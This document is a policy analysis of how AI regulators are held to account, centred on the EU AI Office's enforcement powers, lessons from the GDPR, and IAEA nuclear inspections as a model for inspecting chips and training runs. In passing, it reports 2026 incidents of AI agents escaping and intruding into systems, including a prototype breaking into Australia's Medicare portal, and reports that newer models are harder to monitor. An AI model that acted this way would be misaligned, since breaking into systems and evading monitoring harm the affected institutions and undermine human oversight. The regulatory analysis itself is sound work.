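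An influential 2007 account by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, publishing reports is not enough. When OpenAI's Jason Kwon appeared before the Australian parliament, members had documents about the breach and could question him. Most of the relationship Bovens describes was therefore present, but the prospect of consequences was weak because Australia had no AI safety regulator that could impose a penalty.

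Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, writing in 2005, identified seven mechanisms that can hold powerful actors to account in world politics. Applied to an AI regulator, they might look like this:

| Mechanism | Who asks the questions | Information they need | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The regulator's own leaders | Staff files and decisions | Dismissal |
| Supervisory | Member states | Audits and detection results | A new head or narrower mandate |
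| Fiscal | Governments that pay for it | Accounts | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts or an appeals tribunal | Reasons and evidence for a decision | Overturning the decision |
| Market | Investors and customers | Published test results | Ignoring its certificates |
| Peer | Other regulators and testers | Methods and raw data | Refusing to recognise its tests |
| Public reputational | Journalists, researchers and voters | Public reports | Loss of trust |

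An accountability mechanism fails if any of its parts is missing. For AI, the missing part will often be information, since publishing the details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. Market and public accountability would then be weak, so the regulator would need to answer to a court or committee allowed to see secret evidence.

Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability to those who gave an actor its power from accountability to those its decisions affect. If Barbados did not join an AI regulator, it could not vote on the regulator's budget or replace its head, but a dangerous model that the regulator approved could still hack Barbadian banks. If non-members had the right to complain and receive a reasoned reply, they would have some influence, though less than a vote would give them.

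Evaluators can measure much of a regulator's accountability by recording how often it answers questions on time, how long appeals take, whether non-members get a hearing, and how many of an outside auditor's recommendations it carries out. Sanctions against the regulator are harder to interpret. If an appeals tribunal never overturns a decision, the regulator may be excellent, or the tribunal may be afraid of it. An independent panel could help tell which by deciding a random sample of cases again, without knowing the original results, and comparing its decisions with the regulator's.

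Lall's finding about autonomy suggests that more accountability to member states could make performance worse if states use their control for narrow interests. For example, testing probably won't improve if a ministry can cut the regulator's budget whenever a company from its country fails a test. Courts and outside auditors are less likely to cause this problem, because they can judge the regulator's decisions afterward without dictating them.

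Golpayegani and colleagues found that accountability, a core principle in the early guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI, is less prominent in the AI Act and related texts, which focus more on compliance and enforcement. This doesn't necessarily mean accountability has weakened. A law can create it without using the word, for example by letting companies challenge fines in court, and a count of topics can miss this. But enforcement rules mostly cover companies' obligations to the regulator, so a law can contain many of them without specifying the regulator's obligations to anyone else.

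## The EU's AI Office

The European Union has the only supranational regulator that can order a company to take a frontier model off the market. National authorities enforce most of the EU's 2024 AI Act, but not its rules for general-purpose models. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce those rules and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office.

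This arrangement has all three of Etzioni's elements. Commissioners take no instructions from governments, member states must accept the decisions, and the Office deals with companies directly. On the ladder of delegation, the Commission can set standards, test models and impose penalties, but developers do not need a licence from it to release a model, so the Office has to find a problem and then intervene.

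### Which models count

The Act's basic duties cover any model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable or widespread enough to do serious damage across the EU.

The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). A common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

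where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

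Developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below it, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users. It can change the threshold to keep up with the technology. To prevent the Commission from freely rewriting its own mandate, Parliament or the Council, where member governments sit, can object within three months, and either can extend that period to six.

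### What developers must do

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists developers' basic duties. They must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation unless their model has systemic risk.

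Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess, including the two with the strongest case for a supranational regulator, biological misuse and loss of control. The code also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, whereas the Act only requires reporting "without undue delay".

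OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, though the Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### From a question to a recall

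The Commission's powers over models form a sequence, though it need not use every step.

| Step | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | State the purpose, deadline and possible fines |
| Evaluation | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if needed | Consult the member states' AI Board; the information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
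| Mitigation | Require safeguards | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Market restriction | Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply |

Before most of these steps, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is quicker than a legal dispute, but it leaves a lot to private negotiation.

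The 3% limit on fines applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If skipping some safety work would save it €400 million, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of having to pay were above about 27%. Losing the EU market could cost the developer far more than 3% of its turnover, so forced withdrawal is probably the stronger threat. That threat is much weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

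In July 2026 a reform called the Digital Omnibus on AI gave the Office more powers over AI systems, the products that companies build around models. It took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Office now supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

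For these systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets officials enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. A company that obstructs them may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The premises must be in the EU, so the Office can search a developer's branch in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco.

### Reach over foreign companies

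The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU who can answer for it. The Commission wrote to both Chinese and American developers in its first round of requests, according to Arab48.

This is the market-access threat from the five-state example, made by a body that represents 27 countries. It gives the Office influence that Australia and Barbados mostly lack over how a Californian company tests its models. But the Act does not cover military AI. A company could also sell its riskiest model only outside Europe, which would do little to protect Europeans from a pathogen or an escaped agent.

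### The first four months

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Office sent its first information requests within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. Arab48 says the 30 or so replies were about safety,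 but Mondaq's account is more specific.

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. But the Act does not provide for voluntary requests about models, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not answer or gives a misleading answer.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

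Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions, and in November it asked for more details, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

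Unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement against model developers, the Commission has announced no evaluation, recall or fine, and no court has ruled on one.

The Commission's cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, suggest how long an AI case might take. The Commission took about 24 months from opening a case to fining X, 28 months for AliExpress and 19 months for Temu. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029, when the models involved will be several generations old. The Commission can require safeguards sooner, and how it uses that power will be a better test of the Office than the size of its first fine.

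The two laws also increasingly cover the same companies. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August and gave it until the end of December to meet the extra duties. On 2 December, the Office also began sharing enforcement of a new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaches at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

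### Staff and money

When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it announced a staff of more than 140. In 2025 the Office had about 125, many of whom worked on things other than regulation, such as research funding and promoting the use of AI. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing models for serious risks. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search its own records for incidents, and at that rate would spend €9 million in about three weeks.

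The Office can make companies do much of the work, so it doesn't need to match their spending, but it does need enough specialists to notice when a company's answer is incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute, with a budget of about £66 million in 2025, has more money for testing than the Office but no power to compel developers to do anything.

The Omnibus says that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both passages leave the amount to the normal budget procedure, so neither guarantees any posts. The Office can recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but it must pay for the investigation first.

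### Who checks the Office

Member states and Parliament have more control over the Office's rules than over its individual decisions. Either Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to amend technical rules such as the compute threshold, but neither can veto a fine. Parliament can question commissioners and refuse to approve their accounts. To remove a commissioner against the president's wishes, however, it must dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, which it has never done.

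The Office must consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, before evaluating a model, but the Board can't block the evaluation. A scientific panel of 60 experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model, or ask the Commission to demand information for the panel's own work. The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to, so the panel is better placed to reveal that the Office has missed something than to make it act.

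Two other bodies can criticise the Office but cannot overturn its decisions. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of poor administration from people and companies in the EU, but companies based elsewhere cannot complain to it. The European Court of Auditors examines whether the EU spends its money well. In a 2024 report on EU investment in AI, the Court criticised weak coordination and monitoring, but it has not yet audited how well the Office reduces risk.

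The strongest check is the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. EU judges do rule against the Commission in large cases. They annulled a €1.06 billion competition fine against Intel, but the Commission had imposed it in 2009 and the dispute lasted until 2024. A wrongly recalled model would be worthless long before a final judgment, unless the court suspended the recall in the meantime.

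None of these bodies makes the Office independent of the Commission. In the Act, "AI Office" means the Commission, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, whose president accuses it of using technology laws against American firms. A commissioner might hesitate to recall an American model during tariff talks.

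American pressure clearly doesn't prevent every penalty. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets, as etailment reports, and AliExpress €550 million under the DSA. But outsiders cannot see the cases the Commission decided not to open, and it has not named the companies that received its August requests.

A separate agency could be further from trade policy, but EU law would limit its power. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about a levy on scrap metal, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution can hand over clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion to make policy. The court became more flexible in 2014, when it let the EU's securities agency ban short selling in emergencies because the law set precise conditions and judges could review any ban.

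Deciding whether a model's risks justify a recall takes a great deal of judgment. An AI agency could probably test models and recommend action, but the Commission might have to take the final decision, as it does after the EU's medicines agency assesses a drug. (The European Central Bank can supervise banks more independently because the treaties provide for it.) Keeping the Office inside the Commission avoids the *Meroni* problem but leaves safety decisions with politicians who have other things to bargain over.

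### What Article 112 will measure

Article 112 of the Act sets out when the Commission must evaluate the law. The Omnibus postponed several duties but left these dates alone. The main evaluations, as the European Commission's *Article 112* lists them, are:

| Due | Subject | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Supervision and governance | National authorities' resources, fines, technical standards and new companies |
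| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office | Whether its powers and resources are sufficient |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes for lower-risk AI | Their "impact and effectiveness" |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act | The structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | The first years of experience |

The Commission must also review the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year.

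The postponements will leave the 2028 evaluation with little evidence about high-risk AI. Duties for uses such as hiring will have applied for only eight months, and duties for AI in regulated products start on the day the report is due. General-purpose models will be easier to assess because the Commission will have had enforcement powers over them for two years.

The indicators mostly measure activity. A national authority could hire more staff, issue more fines and adopt more standards without making AI any safer. The number of new companies could show whether the law discourages business, but not whether it prevents harm. The review of the Office has to assess only whether it has sufficient powers and resources, and an organisation reviewing itself is unlikely to conclude that it has too much of either. The only explicit request for evidence of impact concerns voluntary codes for lower-risk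 AI, where there is less harm to prevent.

Article 112 tells the Commission to consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, and the Commission's usual five evaluation criteria would let it ask harder questions. It will also have useful data, since developers have to report serious incidents and Mätzler mentions new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. If these sources produce two reasonably independent lists of incidents, the Office could estimate how many incidents nobody reported. It could also test how well its own evaluators detect problems.

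The Commission has set itself a better test under the Digital Services Act. After fining Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, it accepted the company's plan to fix some of the problems. Temu has four months to carry out the plan, with an outside audit, and the Commission will then judge whether the measures limit the risk to consumers, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. The AI Office could likewise retest the safeguards in AI models after each fix.

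### What eight years of the GDPR suggest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018, so it has a much longer enforcement record than the AI Act. By January 2025 regulators had imposed fines of about €5.9 billion, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Ireland's regulator imposed about €3.5 billion of that, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, and the regulator in the headquarters country usually leads the case.

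The largest fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion against Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, came five years after the law took effect. The privacy group noyb calculated that only 1.3% of cases before national authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Noyb campaigns for more enforcement, and many complaints are probably minor or unfounded, but the €5.9 billion total in fines is still a poor guide to how regulators treat an ordinary complaint.

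The AI Act avoids the Irish bottleneck by giving one body exclusive power over models, but it loses the safeguard of joint review. When Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp up to €50 million, other countries' regulators objected, and their joint board made Ireland reconsider. The final fine was €225 million. If the AI Office is too lenient with a developer, national regulators can complain to it but cannot outvote it.

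Fines are also an output, and the evidence on outcomes is less encouraging. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies, many of which collect data about visitors, by about 15% just after the GDPR took effect, but were using as many as before by the end of 2018. France imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, in January 2019. Websites may have changed their behaviour because they expected strict enforcement, then relaxed when it didn't come. If so, the AI Office's enforcement in its first year or two matters more than the total it eventually imposes in fines.

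### Too heavy or too weak

Critics who think the Act burdens innovation can cite the preamble to the Omnibus, where EU lawmakers wrote that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Parliament and the Council therefore postponed the high-risk duties, some by 16 months. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive and dozens of other European business leaders had asked for a two-year pause.

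Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps on Google's store out of the market and halved the number of new ones. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been careless with data, so their exit was not entirely a loss, but the fall in new apps is a warning for small companies.

Most of this evidence is about particular uses of AI and small developers. The rules for frontier models, which the Omnibus did not postpone, apply to a few companies that already spend enormous sums on training. Mistral signed the code of practice in the same month its chief executive asked for the pause. The case that the frontier rules hold back innovation is therefore fairly weak so far, though nobody can count the models that companies decided not to release in Europe.

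The opposite criticism concerns frontier AI more directly. In November 2026, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves. Companies report their own computing power and test results. According to Uuk, the signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check these claims and to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market.

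The signatories can point to the year's intrusions, which took place while the duties already applied. The intrusions show that having rules was not enough, but they don't show that the rules are too weak, because the Commission could not enforce them for much of that time. The Commission now has the legal power to test models and see source code. As far as anyone outside can tell, it has not completed an evaluation that confirms or contradicts a developer's own results.

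The law itself may have a more serious gap. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but the Act exempts research before release, when several of the 2026 intrusions happened. To get around this, Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the intrusions as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the courts accept that argument, the Office could demand better precautions for unreleased prototypes like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, at least from companies that also sell models in the EU. Otherwise, the Office may have little power over a model before its release.

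## International nuclear inspections

People who want a world body for AI, including Sam Altman, name the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model more often than any other organization. Its inspectors count uranium and plutonium in countries that deeply distrust one another. They do this without the leverage the EU has over foreign AI developers, who must follow its rules if they want to sell in its market.

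Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote nuclear power and to check that nobody used it as cover for making weapons. Most of its inspections now check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections, while the five that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons.

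States have delegated inspection to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is only partly supranational. Its inspectors take no instructions from governments, but government representatives on its 35-member Board of Governors judge what the inspectors find. The agency's agreements are also with states, not with the companies that run nuclear plants.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

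The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls its checks "safeguards". Nearly every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The state describes its plants and lists its material, and inspectors compare the list with what they find.

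Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 320 kg left. If inspectors find 318 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", which may be due to theft or just imprecise measurement. The ambiguity is worse at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its count could be off by 80 kg, which is enough for ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard.

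Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. Once they have measured the material in a container, they can seal the container and later check only the seal. If they lose track of the material, they have to measure it again. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might cheat, such as doctoring records, swapping real fuel for dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for an inspection. In 2024 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

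The Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, helps inspectors look for nuclear plants that a state has not declared. The state must also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. They take dust samples, which can reveal uranium processing from years before. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

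The IAEA publishes conclusions each year about the states it inspects. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them under comprehensive agreements. For 75 of those 182, or about four in ten, it reached its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This requires both an Additional Protocol and no sign of secret nuclear work. For 61 other states with the protocol, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. The total with the broader conclusion was also 75 for 2025, according to a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Even the broader conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of cheating, so some could have gone undetected.

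When inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the Board. The Board can declare the state in non-compliance, demand that it remedy the breach, and report the matter to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

### How much, how soon and how sure

The International Atomic Energy Agency's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts, and uses that estimate to decide how often to inspect.

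| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

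The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, so some critics consider the IAEA's "significant quantities" too large. The figures in its glossary include manufacturing losses and are not meant as the minimum needed for a bomb. The detection deadlines look harder to defend, because a state that had prepared everything else in advance could take highly enriched uranium the day after an inspection and make it into bomb parts before the next monthly check.

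Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store has *N* containers and the state has secretly emptied *d* of them. If inspectors check *n*, each empty container has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the check, and all *d* escape with a chance of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of failure that the agency will accept, gives

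*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

If each of 100 containers holds 1.6 kg of plutonium, a state must empty five to get 8 kg. Inspectors must check about 13 containers to have a 50% chance of finding at least one empty, and about 37 to have a 90% chance. The glossary uses 50% in an example about fresh reactor fuel. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how much each container holds.

| Plutonium per container | Containers a state must empty | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
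|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 50 | 90 |
| 1.6 kg | 5 | 13 | 37 |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 4 | 11 |

Random checks are good at catching a state that has to cheat in many places, but they often miss one that needs to cheat only once. The rule also assumes that a check always exposes an empty container. If a check works only 80% of the time, 37 checks of the 1.6 kg containers give about an 83% chance of detection instead of 90%. *N* includes only containers on the list, so sampling cannot find plutonium that the state never declared.

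### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Inspections can fail because inspectors miss cheating, because a state shuts them out, or because other governments do not act on the findings. The agency's three best-known cases went wrong in different ways.

| Case | Did inspectors detect the cheating? | Did they have access? | Did other states act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Only to declared sites | Not until after a war |
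| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Yes, within months | Not to the sites that mattered | Talks, but no UN sanctions until 2006 |
| Iran before 2002 | No | Mostly to declared sites | Sanctions from 2006 |
| Iran since 2021 | In part | Less each year, then almost none | Divided, and two went to war |

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. In November 1990 they accounted for all the declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council let the agency go anywhere in Iraq, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, next to buildings inspectors had been visiting for years.

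The inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but governments had designed a system that was likely to miss it. Inspectors checked declared material and seldom asked to see anything else. Western companies sold Iraq equipment for the programme, and governments shared little intelligence with the agency. Inspectors did much better with full access. They dismantled the programme in the 1990s, and in March 2003 they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States then invaded, and its own search later confirmed that Iraq had not revived the programme.

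North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Within months, inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only urged it to comply.

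A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium programme, and inspectors monitored the freeze. North Korea expelled them in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. The International Atomic Energy Agency had detected North Korea's false declaration early, but its inspectors still could not get access, and governments had no agreed response when North Korea refused it.

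In Iran, as in Iraq, inspectors at first missed secret nuclear work. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the agency then established that Iran had hidden nuclear activities for about 18 years. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council demanded that Iran stop certain activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and more inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors.

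Inspectors could follow Iran's declared uranium closely. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stock contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for the approximate amount from which one bomb might be made. Newspapers' figure of ten potential weapons is based on this unit and assumes that Iran would enrich the uranium further.

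The day before the attack, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate on undeclared material and sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began first, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never seen the plant, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material.

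Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in July 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In its June report, the agency used commercial satellite images to describe regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not tell whether any uranium had left. The only declared site its inspectors had entered that spring was the Bushehr power plant. In mid-November, the agency repeated that it could not rule out diversion. By then it had gone 17 months without checking material that it would normally check monthly.

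The agency lists 13 declared facilities in Iran that the 2025 attacks did not affect, but in June it had access to only the three at Bushehr. Damage therefore does not fully explain the lack of access. Iran's ambassador to the agency says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", which may be true of some tunnels. A country at war also has an obvious reason to hide where its uranium is.

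The IAEA Board took 15 months to refer Iran to the UN Security Council after finding it non-compliant. It voted for the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

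Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" when the Board met again on 19 November. The agency had already reduced its demands. It was asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

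Iran is responsible for years of poor cooperation before the war. But the United States, which helped propose the referral, had bombed sites it wanted inspectors to see. Better measurement would not have solved either problem.

### Who inspects the inspectors

The IAEA reports on its own performance mainly through the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes to its Board. The report sets out the agency's conclusions about states, the work behind them and the problems inspectors met. It can contain bad news, as when the director general told the Board in the report for 2025 that the agency could draw no conclusion about Iran's previously declared nuclear material. The Board noted this in a June resolution.

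An internal oversight office audits and evaluates the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and member states appoint a national audit office as its external auditor. Both offices can find wasted money, weak management or late inspections, but they cannot discover a secret enrichment plant that the inspectors missed.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has also reviewed the agency because the United States is its largest funder. In 2005 the GAO praised the stronger safeguards but found that the agency had a limited ability to assess how well they worked. Experts told the GAO that a determined country could still hide a weapons programme. In 2013 the GAO criticised the agency for not clearly explaining a newer approach, in which inspectors consider a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of applying the same checks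 to every plant. Some governments, notably Russia's, feared that the approach would allow political judgements. According to the glossary, the method uses objective factors and does not judge a state's intentions.

None of these reviews can measure how many states have been deterred by inspections, an effect the glossary describes as "essentially non-quantifiable". The yearly report would also be the same whether a state had no secret programme or had hidden one well.

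Outside evidence about detection is discouraging. At least five states with comprehensive safeguards agreements ran serious covert programmes, namely Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. Inspectors' own measurements provided the first strong evidence of a false declaration only in North Korea. In the other four states, that evidence came from war, foreign intelligence, an opposition group or the government's confession. However, inspections failed to deter these five states, so they provide little evidence about other states.

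A more hopeful sign is that nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Inspections may have helped, but so may American security guarantees, export controls and the cost of a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 that joining the NPT made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states choose whether to join. Their estimate covers the treaty as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of inspections.

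### Uranium, chips and models

An AI inspectorate could count chips, data centres or trained models, and the comparison with nuclear inspections fits some of these much better than others.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Large data centres | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, one by one | Yes | Hardly, because copying is almost free |
| Can they find it if someone hides it? | Often, from dust samples | Hard after smuggling | Usually, from their size and power use | Very hard |
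| Can they tell safe from dangerous use? | Partly, from enrichment | Not from the chip alone | Not from outside | Only by testing, and imperfectly |
| Who owns it? | States and companies | Mostly companies | Mostly companies | Companies, or anyone if the weights are open |

Belfield, who supports the analogy, bases it on the first half of the table. Frontier training is detectable and quantifiable, and so few companies do it that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of them. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run might need a data centre that draws five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and would be hard to hide.

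Chips could have their own significant quantity. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. About 32,000 chips would reach that total in three months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100.

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2036 as it is today, but developers keep finding cheaper ways to train equally capable AI models. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in cost every two years. If the whole saving came from needing fewer chips, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today might take 3,200 in two years and 320 in four. The inspectorate would have to keep lowering its chip threshold and would soon be counting chips in ordinary businesses.

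Under the sampling rule, if a developer hides a training run in one of 100 listed data centres, inspectors must visit 90 to have a 90% chance of finding it. If the run is spread across five centres, 37 visits are enough. Splitting a run therefore makes it harder to see from a satellite but easier to catch by random inspection, as long as all the sites are on the list and inspectors can recognise a fragment of the run. The last condition is hard to meet because a computer may keep no record of last month's work, whereas uranium leaves particles behind.

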